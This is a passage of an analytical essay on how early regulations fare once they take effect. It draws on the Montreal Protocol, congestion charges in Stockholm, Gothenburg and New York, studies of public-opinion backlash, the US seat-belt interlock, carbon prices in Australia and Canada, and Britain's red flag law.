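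The argument over how quickly to end CFC production continued. In January 1990 DuPont told Congress that stopping by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that in October 1991 the company moved its own deadline to 1996, citing new evidence that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. In the chemical industry, as in the car industry, companies' predictions of disaster were evidently a poor guide to what they could do.

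### Did the substitutes come first?

Many people give the protocol much less credit. They say that substitutes already existed, producers were ready to sell them, and governments only required what would have happened anyway. The New York Times said in 2002 that the treaty had succeeded largely because substitutes were readily available, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. The economist Scott Barrett's model of environmental treaties supports this view, since it predicts that many countries will join only when joining costs them little.

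Maxwell and Briscoe make a strong case that DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs. The American ban on CFC sprays had left US producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices had been flat for more than a decade. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also preferred an international limit to a strict American one, which would have left its European competitors free to keep making CFCs, as they had after 1978.

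Companies had little reason to turn possible substitutes into products until governments limited CFCs. DuPont had identified replacements by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research because no customer would pay more for them while CFCs were legal and cheap. Maxwell and Briscoe say that the market for substitutes depended on governments to create it.

Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by nearly 400% relative to patents on industrial chemicals with similar uses and no connection to ozone. The increase was about 135% under a second, more cautious method. Scientific articles followed much the same pattern.

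European producers had suspected in 1986 that DuPont was hiding a breakthrough. Dugoua reasons that companies with secret inventions would have rushed to patent them before a rival could once a market was certain, but the monthly patent figures rose gradually. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start. But press reports from 1988 suggest that the hard work was still to come. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, DuPont officials said that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, users complained that nothing matched the existing gases.

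One weakness in the patent evidence is that the scientific case against CFCs grew stronger within six months of the signing. Companies may have started their research because of the science, expecting governments to act on it with or without a treaty. Dugoua tests whether consumer pressure explains the rise in patents, and finds that they also increased for substitutes that consumers never encounter. That does not rule out the expectation of new national laws as a cause. The estimate also combines the effects of the treaty, its later revisions and the laws that carried them out.

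The rival account is more convincing for the later steps. According to Chemical Week's *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*, the 1992 adjustment brought the treaty into line with plans that the United States and Europe had already announced. By then the protocol probably mattered mainly because it held other industrial countries to the same dates. The rival account is least convincing for 1987, when companies had promising chemicals for the largest uses, such as refrigeration, but no tested product to sell.

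Some of the replacements also came from companies that had never made CFCs. Electronics firms had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and DuPont hoped to sell them a new solvent. Many switched instead to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. If a government had waited for DuPont's substitute before regulating, it would have been waiting for a product that much of the industry did not need.

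### Why the two rules lasted

Both rules had a number and a date that anyone could check. Legislators can move dates, as the European Union has done with parts of its AI Act, but they have to do it openly. Each time Congress gave carmakers more time, it kept the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits in the law, so the next argument was about when to meet them.

Both rules also gave some companies a reason to want them enforced. Makers of catalysts could sell converters only if carmakers had to clean up, and DuPont could sell expensive substitutes only if its rivals had to stop selling cheap CFCs. Few of the firms paying Australia's carbon price stood to gain in this way. Such support is easily lost if governments are quick to relax a limit, because a company that invested early then loses its advantage, as Leventhal warned, and has less reason to go first next time.

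The rules differed most in how they could change. The EPA could suspend the car limits but could not bring them forward, and Congress did not tighten them again until 1990. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten or loosen its schedule, and they tightened it because reviewers kept finding more damage to the ozone layer. They could change the dates without reconsidering whether to limit CFCs at all, much as Britain could allow embryo research for new purposes without reconsidering the 14-day limit.

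The procedure also helped when a substitute turned out to be harmful. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early replacement for CFCs, also damage ozone, though less. In 2007 members used an adjustment to phase them out sooner. The deadline for ending their use in new equipment in developed countries moved from 2030 to 2020, according to FacilitiesNet's *MOP-19 Sets Accelerated Phaseout for HCFCs*. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next replacement, don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the treaty's list, so members needed an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali in 2016.

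## What happens to public opinion after the rule takes effect

DuPont accepted an end to CFCs once it expected to sell the substitutes. Voters' reactions to a law are harder to predict, because they rarely gain or lose as much from it as a chemical company does. Politicians who pass an unpopular law usually hope that people will come to accept it, as Swedes did within two months of switching to driving on the right. In Britain, the main survey of social attitudes first found support for the death penalty below half in 2014, 49 years after Parliament stopped the hanging of murderers.

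### Three predictions

*Policy feedback* is the effect of a law, once in force, on what the public and interest groups want. The effect could either strengthen or weaken support for the law, but scholars mostly use the term for laws that build their own support. The usual example is Social Security, the American old-age pension, which retired people defend fiercely and younger people support just as much. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, trace the idea to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "a new policy creates a new politics".

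*Backlash* is a shift in public opinion against a law's aim, caused by the law. Once the law is in force, people who had no strong view may decide that it threatens something they care about.

The *thermostat* model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995, predicts that the public will ask for less of a policy after the government supplies more of it, much as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room is warm. Suppose that each voter has a preferred level of some policy, P*, and that the actual level is P. Pollsters usually ask whether the government should do more or less, and the answer depends on the gap between the two:

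R = P* − P

A voter who thinks drivers should pay €3 to enter the city centre will ask for a higher charge while entry is free. If the council then sets the charge at €5, she will ask for a lower one. Her answer has reversed although she still wants €3, and on a chart of poll results the reversal looks the same as backlash.

To tell a backlash from a thermostatic response, a pollster has to ask whether people want more or less of a policy, and also what level they want or whether they would keep the law. The preferred level should fall after a backlash, rise if the law builds its own support, and stay the same under the thermostat model. The thermostat model also predicts that demand for a policy will recover when a government cuts it.

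To tell whether a law changed opinion, researchers need polls from before the law as well as after it, because legislatures often act when opinion is already moving. They also need polls from places without the law, to account for whatever is changing opinion everywhere. Questioning the same people twice helps a great deal, since it shows whether the people the law affected are the ones who changed their minds. Hardly any study has all three kinds of data.

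People can read almost anything into a national trend alone. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Which Political Victories Cause Backlash?* notes that Americans became noticeably more favourable to abortion rights after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, as the thermostat model predicts. The post finds no matching turn against same-sex marriage after the court legalised it in 2015, or against government health care after the 2010 health insurance law, and it concedes that with about five examples the pattern may be random. Even the abortion figures don't do much to distinguish the thermostat model from backlash, because both predict the same first reaction.

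### Congestion charges

Charges for driving into a crowded city centre are a good case to study because drivers notice them and researchers have surveyed several cities before and after the charges began.

In 2002 the Social Democratic mayor of Stockholm promised that the city would have no road tolls during the next term. The Social Democrats won the election but needed the Green party's votes to govern the country, and in return the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in Stockholm. Eliasson (2014) writes in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that the opposition, furious and fairly sure of winning, called for a referendum. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea because it would let people vote for the party and against the charge. The politicians decided to hold the vote after the trial, and Eliasson writes that this timing "turned out to be of crucial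 importance".

Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around the inner city, up to €6 a day (Eliasson, 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). Traffic across the ring settled at about 22% below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. The share of newspaper articles about the charges that were positive rose from 3% before the trial to 42% afterwards, while the negative share fell from 39% to 22%.

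Estimates of support for Stockholm's congestion charges before the trial vary. In Eliasson's surveys, about two thirds of people were against the charges, while Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) cites a poll with 43% in favour. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that support for the trial fell significantly between 2004 and 2005, as the start approached, then reached 54% in the last poll taken while the trial was running. In September 2006, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charges. Including the votes held in some surrounding municipalities gives a majority against, but only municipalities with centre-right councils and polls showing opposition held votes.

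Centre-right parties won the national and city elections on the same day as Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges. They had promised to respect the city's vote, and they brought the charges back in August 2007. Support reached about 70% by 2011. By late 2013 these former opponents had agreed to raise the charges substantially, and the left complained that the increase was too small and too late.

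Edinburgh's council held a referendum on a congestion charge in February 2005, before introducing it. About 74% voted against, and the council dropped the plan. Manchester's voters rejected a similar scheme by 79% to 21% in 2008. A trial might not have changed opinion in these cities as it did in Stockholm, where between a third and two fifths of people already favoured a charge beforehand.

Experience with a rule doesn't always win it majority support. Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced congestion charges in January 2013. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes were very negative beforehand and became more positive, both among commuters who changed how they travelled and among those who kept driving and paid. KTH, the Stockholm university where several of the researchers worked, described opinion after a year as evenly divided.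 Yet in September 2014, after 20 months of charges, 57% voted against them. The vote was advisory, and the city kept the charges, having already committed the money to a package of transport projects, including a rail tunnel, that it was building with the national government.

| City and year of vote | Had drivers paid the charge before voting? | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, 2005 | No | 74% against | Council dropped the plan |
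| Stockholm, 2006 | Yes, for seven months | 53% in favour | Charges returned in 2007 |
| Manchester, 2008 | No | 79% against | Councils dropped the plan |
| Gothenburg, 2014 | Yes, for 20 months | 57% against | Charges stayed |

*The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review of the first ten years, found that support then rose in Stockholm and fell in Gothenburg, widening the gap between the two cities. Gothenburg had much less congestion. Its leaders presented the charge as an environmental measure, but its main purpose was to raise money, and many residents probably realized this.

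New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. The governor had postponed the scheme the previous June, five months before an election, and revived it at a lower price after the election. Polls shortly before the charge began found about half of the state's voters opposed and fewer than a third in favour. Within a few months, more city voters wanted to keep the charge than to end it, though voters across the state still leaned towards ending it. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval in February 2025, but a judge stopped it. New York has not held a referendum on the charge, so the only evidence of public opinion is from polls, but the early shift resembles Stockholm's.

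### Getting used to a charge and being persuaded of it

Drivers in Stockholm may have changed their minds because they saw the queues shrink. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) took this view in *The Stockholm congestion*, calling the noticeable improvement in travel times "pivotal" to the change in attitudes.

Five years later Eliasson had largely abandoned this explanation. He compared six surveys taken between 2004 and 2011. In each survey, people who believed the charges worked, or who paid little, were much more likely to support them. But beliefs about the effects changed only slightly over those years, while support rose in every group, so changes in belief can't explain much of the increase.

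Respondents also didn't seem to notice how much they had changed. When asked to look back, they reported less than half of the shift in attitudes that earlier surveys had recorded, and only about a quarter of the drop in car trips.

*Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014) used two rounds of postal surveys in Gothenburg to estimate how much each possible cause contributed to the change in residents' attitudes. The main cause was status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. None of the change came from benefits turning out larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from four cities. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) reports that Stockholm residents were no more supportive of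 congestion charges than people in the comparison cities until Stockholm had its own.

Status quo bias can't fully explain the Stockholm result, though. The city had switched the charges off at the end of July, seven weeks before the referendum, so people who simply liked things as they were should have voted against them. Perhaps the trial had changed what people thought of as normal, or perhaps it only removed the fear of chaos.

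Another explanation, from Eliasson, is that people asked about something unfamiliar tend to borrow an opinion from something similar. A "road toll" reminds them of taxes, while an "environmental charge" reminds them of nature, which about 90% of people in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon thought the government should spend much more on protecting. On this view, people gradually came to associate the charge with the environment rather than with taxes. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because liking the charge and believing that it works reinforce each other. Maria Börjesson, who worked on the Gothenburg survey, described this to KTH as a feedback loop.

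Whether people are persuaded by a rule or merely used to it matters most when somebody wants to change it. A driver who is convinced that charging clears the roads should welcome higher charges on more roads, at least up to a point, but a driver who is merely used to paying €2 has no such reason. Slides published by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, show that Swedish support rose after the charges began and fell after they were revised. Habit would produce this pattern, but so would most people wanting a moderate charge and getting a larger one. Either way, this kind of support protects a rule against repeal but does little for anyone who hopes to tighten it. The Montreal Protocol's members avoided this problem because they could bring forward the end of CFCs without asking voters.

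### When people judge a law as a whole

The American welfare reform of 1996 ended open-ended cash support for poor families, required recipients to work, and limited how long they could claim. Some Democrats hoped the public would then stop associating welfare with idleness, and so become more generous to the poor and more favorable to the party. In 2007 the political scientists Joe Soss and Sanford Schram compared survey answers from before and after the reform and found little sign of any of these changes.

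One theory is that a law changes mass opinion through experience only if people can see it and it affects their own lives. Welfare reform was very visible but distant for most Americans. Few of them ever dealt with a welfare office, so they learned about the reform from politicians and the press, who described it in terms people already held opinions about. A congestion charge, by contrast, meets both conditions.

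The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, should then have changed the minds of the people it insured. Jacobs and Mettler tested this by interviewing 1,200 adults in the autumn of 2010, including an extra 200 from low-income households, and returning to the same people in 2012 and 2014. Two thirds of the original group answered in 2014, nine months after the law expanded public insurance for the poor.

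People who gained insurance had about 2.7 times the odds of saying the law had a greater effect on their access to care as people who had been insured all along, though the sample was small and the estimate is imprecise. People with government insurance had about four times the odds of saying so as people insured through an employer, probably because the government's part in their coverage was easier to see. These answers did not differ significantly by party.

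Gaining insurance, however, had no significant effect on whether people favoured the law as a whole. Party and trust in government did, and the strongest predictor was whether someone thought the law was good for the country. That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because people answered both questions in the same 2014 interview, and thinking a law is good for the country is nearly the same as favouring it. The finding about insurance is more useful because it shows that people can know a law has helped them and still oppose it.

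Beliefs about the law's costs also split by party. Over the four years, Republicans and people who distrusted the government became more convinced that the law had raised their own taxes, whatever their experience of it.

### Same-sex marriage, and Wheaton's case for backlash

Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, examined whether laws and court rulings on same-sex marriage had turned people against it. They estimated support in every state for each year from 1992 to 2015, using national polls and the same statistical technique that Lax and Phillips had applied to state policy. They counted a fall in support as backlash only if it was large, lasting, and in the state that had changed its law, so a ban in one state did not count as backlash against a ruling in another.

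| Event in a state | Estimated difference in support for same-sex marriage |
|---|---|
| Legislature passes same-sex marriage or civil unions | 5.1 points higher that year |
| Highest court rules in favour | 1.9 points lower that year |
| Each year that same-sex marriage is legal | 1.2 points higher |
| Voters ratify a constitutional ban | 3.4 points lower that year |
| Each year that the ban is in force | 0.26 points higher |

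Barclay and Flores conclude that court rulings cause a brief dip in support for same-sex marriage and that opinion then follows the law. The dip is only just distinguishable from chance. The long-run gains are more doubtful, because support rose in every state during the period, by an average of 26 points, and their model accounts for the national trend only indirectly, through the number of states that had each kind of law. They read the slow rise under constitutional bans as a backlash against the bans, but support grew under both kinds of law, so some of the growth probably reflects the national trend. Legislators are also more likely to act when support is climbing, so the jump in support in years when a legislature acted may have led to the law rather than resulted from it.

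Wheaton (2022), in *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about American social laws in general. His main case is the equal rights amendments, declaring men and women equal, that many states added to their constitutions in the 1970s. Because states adopted them in different years, he could compare how attitudes changed in a state that had just adopted one with how they changed over the same period in states that had not.

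Men's support for gender equality fell in the states that adopted an amendment. UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?* reports that about 56% of men held favourable views before an amendment passed, and that the share was about 15 points lower afterwards. Women became slightly more favourable. Men in adopting states also moved towards the Republican party, which suggests that the change went beyond how they answered surveys. In states where an amendment reached the ballot and lost, the campaign alone had no significant effect.

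Wheaton explains this with a model in which parents want their children to share their beliefs and know that the law will influence them too. In an invented example, views run from 0 (very conservative) to 10 (very liberal), and a child's view is three-quarters what the parent expresses and one-quarter the law. A parent at 4 who wants her child at 4 can express 4 if the law is also at 4. If the law moves to 8, she has to express about 2.7 to get the same result. A parent at 7 who wants her child at 7 had to express 8 under the old law, but now needs to express only about 6.7. Both parents now express views about 1.3 points more conservative than before, though neither has changed her real beliefs. The shifts are smaller in Wheaton's version because people also dislike straying from what they believe. The model fits his finding that both liberals and conservatives reacted, and that the reaction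 was strongest among men with children.

He then looked at other laws and found that public opinion again moved against the change in almost every case. Bans on same-sex marriage made people warmer towards gay people, and court decisions striking the bans down made them cooler. Looser rules on carrying concealed guns raised support for gun permits. Changes in state income taxes and minimum wages did not shift opinion.

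Some of these results are weaker than the one about the equal rights amendments. Pollsters had asked about interracial marriage only once before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1967, and the data on abortion and the death penalty are also too thin to show whether opinion was already moving. The marijuana result may not be backlash. Wheaton uses a survey question about whether marijuana should be legal, but the law he studies legalised it for medical use. Someone who wanted only patients to have it could have said yes before the law and no afterwards without changing her mind. Wheaton also considers the theory that American opinion swings between liberal and conservative moods. He replies that such swings are national and cover many issues, while the reaction to the amendments was confined to women's rights. This is a good answer to that theory, but it doesn't rule out a thermostatic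 reaction on one issue in one state.

### Why the results conflict

Wheaton's findings on same-sex marriage conflict less with those of Barclay and Flores than they appear to. Wheaton compares a state with other states. If support rises by 10 points elsewhere and 6 points in the state that changed its law, he records a backlash of 4 points, although people in that state are moving towards the law. Barclay and Flores mostly compare a state with its own past. They also asked about marriage, while Wheaton used questions about feelings towards gay people, adoption and military service. Courts also brought about most of the legalisations Wheaton studies, and Barclay and Flores found a dip in support in those cases too.

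The timing of the surveys matters at least as much. In Stockholm, opinion worsened between the decision and the first day of charging, then improved for years. A study that ended in December 2005 would have found backlash, while one that began a month later would have found growing support. The Affordable Care Act panel ended in 2014, when more Americans disliked the law than liked it. By 2017, when repeal was a real possibility, more liked it than disliked it. The shift could reflect people getting used to the law or a thermostatic reaction against the push for repeal. A longer panel might have shown which, but a study of the first four years could not have captured the shift. Opinion doesn't always improve with time, however. Gothenburg's charges lost support as they aged, and Wheaton finds no sign that the reaction to the equal rights amendments faded.

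Some laws also affect people's sense of who they are, while others only take their money or time. Wheaton suggests that this is why social laws provoked a reaction and taxes did not, and a congestion charge is closer to a tax. But a party can also turn a law about money into a matter of identity, as Republicans did when they made opposition to the Affordable Care Act's health insurance subsidies part of being a Republican. Stockholm's centre-right parties opposed the charges just as loudly in 2005, then accepted the referendum, took the revenue for a new bypass and stopped campaigning. After that, no party was telling voters that disliking the charge was part of who they were. The difference between Stockholm and the Affordable Care Act probably owes more to what the losing side did next than to how the two laws worked.

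### When the benefit is something that never happens

Some early rules, such as a ban on a dangerous technology, are meant to prevent a disaster. If they work, voters won't see an improvement such as shorter queues.

People may come to accept a rule even if they never see its benefits. Swedish researchers found that Gothenburg's residents warmed to the congestion charges without finding the benefits any larger than they had expected, mostly because they got used to paying. If the researchers are right, people can get used to any burden that is small, steady and familiar. They could presumably accept a modest licensing fee or a safety test in the same way, without ever seeing the accident it prevents. They are less likely to get used to a heavy or irritating burden, such as the seat-belt interlock.

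A ban on something nobody owns places no daily burden on people, so they have nothing to get used to. It is distant in Soss and Schram's sense, and it usually goes unnoticed as well. Most people who have an opinion of it get it from the politicians and journalists who mention it, and the same is probably true of limits on AI systems that do not exist yet. The ban is safe while no one with an audience attacks it. If a party attacks it, there are no satisfied users to defend it, and the Affordable Care Act shows that even satisfied users may side with their party.

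A rule that prevents a harm may also make people worry about it less. The thermostat model predicts that fewer of them will then ask for stricter rules, and a legislator could easily mistake that for a wish to repeal the existing ones. To tell the two apart, pollsters need to ask whether people want to keep the existing rule, not only whether regulation goes too far.

Harm that happens elsewhere, or is still at an early stage, can partly substitute for direct experience. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska helped turn governments against mining in Antarctica, and yearly measurements of the ozone hole showed the public the damage long before most people could have suffered from it. Lawmakers can produce this kind of evidence by requiring companies to report near misses and publishing the results, but only for harms that have warning signs.

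Lawmakers can't run a complete Stockholm-style trial of a preventive rule. In seven months, people would experience the rule's drawbacks but learn almost nothing about its benefits, because there would very probably have been no disaster in that time even without the rule.

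## Why some early rules were repealed

People can get used to a rule only if it lasts long enough. Congress ended the requirement for seat-belt interlocks, which kept unbelted drivers from starting their cars, about fourteen months after it took effect for new cars. Australia's price on carbon lasted two years, and Canada's carbon charge on household fuel lasted six. Britain's red flag law, which made a man walk ahead of every road locomotive, lasted 31 years, although it affected hardly any motor cars in the first twenty.

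| Rule | In force | Who felt the cost, and how often | Who pressed for repeal | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US seat-belt interlock | August 1973 to October 1974 | Drivers of new cars, at every start | Members of both parties | A warning lasting a few seconds |
| Australian carbon price | July 2012 to July 2014 | Large emitters directly; households in each power bill | The opposition coalition | Renewable energy quotas |
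| Canadian consumer fuel charge | April 2019 to March 2025 | Households, at every fill-up and in each gas bill | The opposition Conservatives | Carbon pricing for industry |
| British red flag law | 1865 to 1896 | Owners of road engines, on every trip | Engineers, farmers and early motorists | A higher speed limit |

### The car that would not start

The interlock was a stopgap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American car safety standards, wanted air bags or belts that fastened automatically. From 1972 it let carmakers fit a warning light and buzzer instead, and nearly all of them did, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. When air bags fell behind schedule, NHTSA turned to the interlock, which was harder to defeat. Carmakers could have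 fitted automatic belts, but they chose interlocks, according to the LSU Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

NHTSA had paid for only one trial, with drivers of rental cars. They wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about half in cars with a buzzer, and 56% in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically reliable. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

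At first, the interlock worked much better on the road than the trial had suggested. Researchers observing traffic at 138 sites found 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974 models, which had interlocks, and 28% in 1973 models, which had buzzers. NHTSA found 67% belt use in interlock cars in 19 cities. Belt use then fell as owners disconnected or bypassed the device.

The interlock annoyed drivers of new cars several times a day, even when they only wanted to move the car up the driveway. It benefited people who would otherwise have been killed or injured in a crash, but hardly any of them could know it. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, says that Congress received more complaint letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor in the same autumn.

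Congress banned interlock requirements without any party having to promise repeal. Louis Wyman, a Republican congressman from New Hampshire, proposed the ban, and the House passed it by 339 votes to 49, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. Carmakers had no reason to defend the device. After the ban became law in October 1974, Chrysler complained that federal regulations made disconnecting interlocks too complicated, and NHTSA explained to a senator that it had no such regulations.

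Congress went further than the letters required. The new law also barred NHTSA from requiring any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, a ban that lasted until 2012, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law. The law also gave Congress a veto over air-bag requirements. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a milder requirement, a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. The new warning had no measurable effect when NHTSA tested it on rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers who had it wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

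The same test showed that a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, with a sensor to detect the usual ways of cheating the system, would have worked best. NHTSA did not require this system, and three decades later both the agency and the carmakers were still wary of anything the public might find intrusive.

### Belt laws after 1984

In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to fit automatic protection, starting with some 1987 models and reaching all cars by 1990. She said the order might lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers wanted to avoid the expense of air bags, so they set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby state legislatures for belt laws. The states did not meet Dole's condition, but they kept passing belt laws, and by 1992 these covered 93% of Americans.

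Belt laws were also unpopular. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over any policy that forced people to buckle up, whether by a device or a fine. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' new belt laws in 1986, but both legislatures had passed replacements by 1994.

An unpopular aim therefore doesn't explain why the interlock failed and the belt laws lasted. A driver who hated belts could ignore a belt law and run a small risk of a modest fine. In most states the risk was smaller still, because police could write a ticket only after stopping the car for something else. Drivers could get around the interlock only by cutting a wire. The belt laws also had a rich industry lobbying for them. Their opponents would have had to win repeal state by state, whereas a single act of Congress ended the interlock.

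A weak law that lasts can be strengthened later. Some states went on to let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt, and many ran publicity campaigns warning of tickets. By 2002, belt use had reached 80% in states that allowed these stops and 69% in states that did not, according to the Transportation Research Board. Under the laws, belt use took many years to reach the level it had reached within months under the interlock, but it has not fallen back.

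### Carbon prices in Australia and Canada

Before Australia's election in August 2010, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, said, "There will be no carbon tax under the government I lead." She fell short of a majority and needed the votes of the Greens, who wanted a price on carbon. Her government legislated one in 2011. From July 2012, a few hundred of Australia's largest emitters paid A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide and passed much of the cost on to their customers. The Treasury expected the average household to pay A$9.90 more a week and get back A$10.10 through tax cuts and higher benefits.

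Australia's carbon tax should have been easy to defend, since the average household would not lose money. But opposition leader Tony Abbott promised to "axe the tax" and keep most of the compensation, so a pensioner who had come out ahead could vote to end the tax and still keep most of the money. The other winners, renewable power companies, were a small lobby. Electricity bills had also been rising for years, mostly because of spending on the grid, which made it easy to blame the tax for increases it had not caused.

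Abbott won in September 2013, and Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014, after newly elected senators took their seats. Less visible policies with the same aim lasted. Parliament reduced the quota for renewable electricity in 2015 but did not abolish it, and from 2016 a separate scheme limited emissions at the largest industrial sites. Labor tightened that scheme in 2023.

Canada's government tried harder to make the compensation visible. Its fuel charge applied from April 2019 in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. Krugel (2025) of The Canadian Press reports that the charge was $80 a tonne by the end, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol and roughly $4 on a gigajoule of heating gas. Most of the money went back to households in quarterly payments. The final payment, in April 2025, gave a family of four up to $456, with a fifth more in rural areas, according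 to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

Suppose a family in the province with the largest payment burned 600 litres of petrol and 30 gigajoules of gas in three months. The charge came to about $106 on the petrol and $120 on the gas, so the payment left the family about $230 ahead, before counting whatever the charge added to the price of food and other goods. But the family saw the cost each time it filled the tank, while the payment arrived as a bank deposit four times a year. Surveys found that many recipients did not know they were getting it.

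The Energy Mix's *Misinformation Won* (2026) attributes the charge's end to false claims and divisive politics. That is probably part of the explanation, but the government also made the charge easier to attack. It raised the price every April, which gave opponents a new increase to campaign against each year. In October 2023 it exempted heating oil for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces. People who heated with gas could reasonably ask why they still had to pay.

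Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, campaigned to "axe the tax", but a Liberal government ended Canada's consumer carbon price. MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* recounts that Mark Carney, who succeeded Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister, did so on his first day in office, 14 March 2025. The Liberals then won the April election. An opposition party can evidently get a rule repealed without winning an election if the government is afraid enough of losing.

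Carney could act that fast because the existing law let the cabinet change the charge's rates by regulation, whereas repealing the charge would have needed an Act of Parliament, according to the accounting firm EY. The cabinet set every rate to zero, which left nothing of the charge. Poilievre held up a printed copy of the law and pointed out that it was still in force, according to webjosh's *Carney kills consumer carbon tax in first move as prime minister*. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, had not let ministers change the 14-day limit on embryo research.

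A rule can last for years and still be repealed, as British Columbia's carbon tax shows. The province had taxed carbon in household fuels since 2008, but 17 years of paying the tax had not created a group that would fight to keep it. The provincial New Democrats campaigned against the tax in the 2009 election and lost. Once in power, they raised it, and so seemed to accept it much as Stockholm's centre-right parties had accepted theirs. Yet when Ottawa stopped requiring provinces to have a consumer carbon price, the New Democratic premier, David Eby, announced that he would end the tax, as Andersen's *Canada to Remove Consumer Carbon Price Effective April 1, 2025* reports.

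Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters. *Canada cuts consumer carbon tax to zero* (Biller) quotes the finance department calling it "a pillar" of the government's economic plan. The industrial price was easier to keep because it had fewer payers and did not appear on petrol receipts, though industrial payers are better organised than motorists. In August 2026 Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, urged Carney to scrap the federal charge because of American tariffs, according to a release from the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, a lobby group (Dahlman, 2026, *Carney needs to scrap industrial carbon tax to make Canada competitive*). In November Ontario moved to cut its own industrial charges, two weeks after big electricity users warned that their rates would jump by 147%. *Ontario's $800-million retreat on industrial carbon pricing* (Findlay, 2026) reports that industry thought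 the cut nowhere near enough.

### The man with the flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to work any self-propelled vehicle on the road. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, to warn riders and help with frightened horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and the fine for a breach could reach £10. Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, some of which weighed twelve tons or more, and members had heard about fatal accidents. The rules made some sense for those machines, but the Act applied them equally to lighter vehicles that had not yet been invented.

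On every trip, owners had to pay an extra man to walk ahead with a flag, and they lost hours of travel time. Horse-carriage businesses and railway companies, which had pressed for strict limits, benefited. By the 1870s, farmers and engineers were mocking the Act. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag from the national rules and let the man walk 20 yards ahead instead of 60, but it still required him and kept the speed limits.

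Parliament did not repeal the early rules for light vehicles until enough people wanted to drive. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, and by 1895 a few wealthy enthusiasts were importing cars to Britain. Both main parties supported repeal. A Liberal minister introduced a bill in 1895, and after his government fell, the Conservatives passed a similar one in 1896. The new act ended the requirement for someone to walk ahead of light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Parliament added number plates and driving licences in 1903 and kept a general speed limit until 1930.

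Commentators have long blamed the Act for Britain's late start in making cars. That seems exaggerated for petrol cars, which the Act obstructed for only about ten years. It may have done more damage to the light steam carriages that British engineers were already building in the 1860s. These could have been improved over the next thirty years, but they had almost no customers.

The red flag law and the interlock both inconvenienced drivers on every journey. The red flag law lasted 31 years and the interlock fourteen months, most likely because the interlock affected far more people. Millions of Americans bought 1974 cars, while few people in Victorian Britain owned road engines. When a technology has few owners, a ban is easier to pass, but a bad ban also takes longer to repeal.

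### The hazard rate

Four well-known repeals cannot show how often laws are repealed, so political scientists borrow a method from medicine. They follow laws from enactment and record repeals each year, as doctors follow patients from diagnosis and record deaths. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance that a law still in force at the start of a year is repealed during that year.

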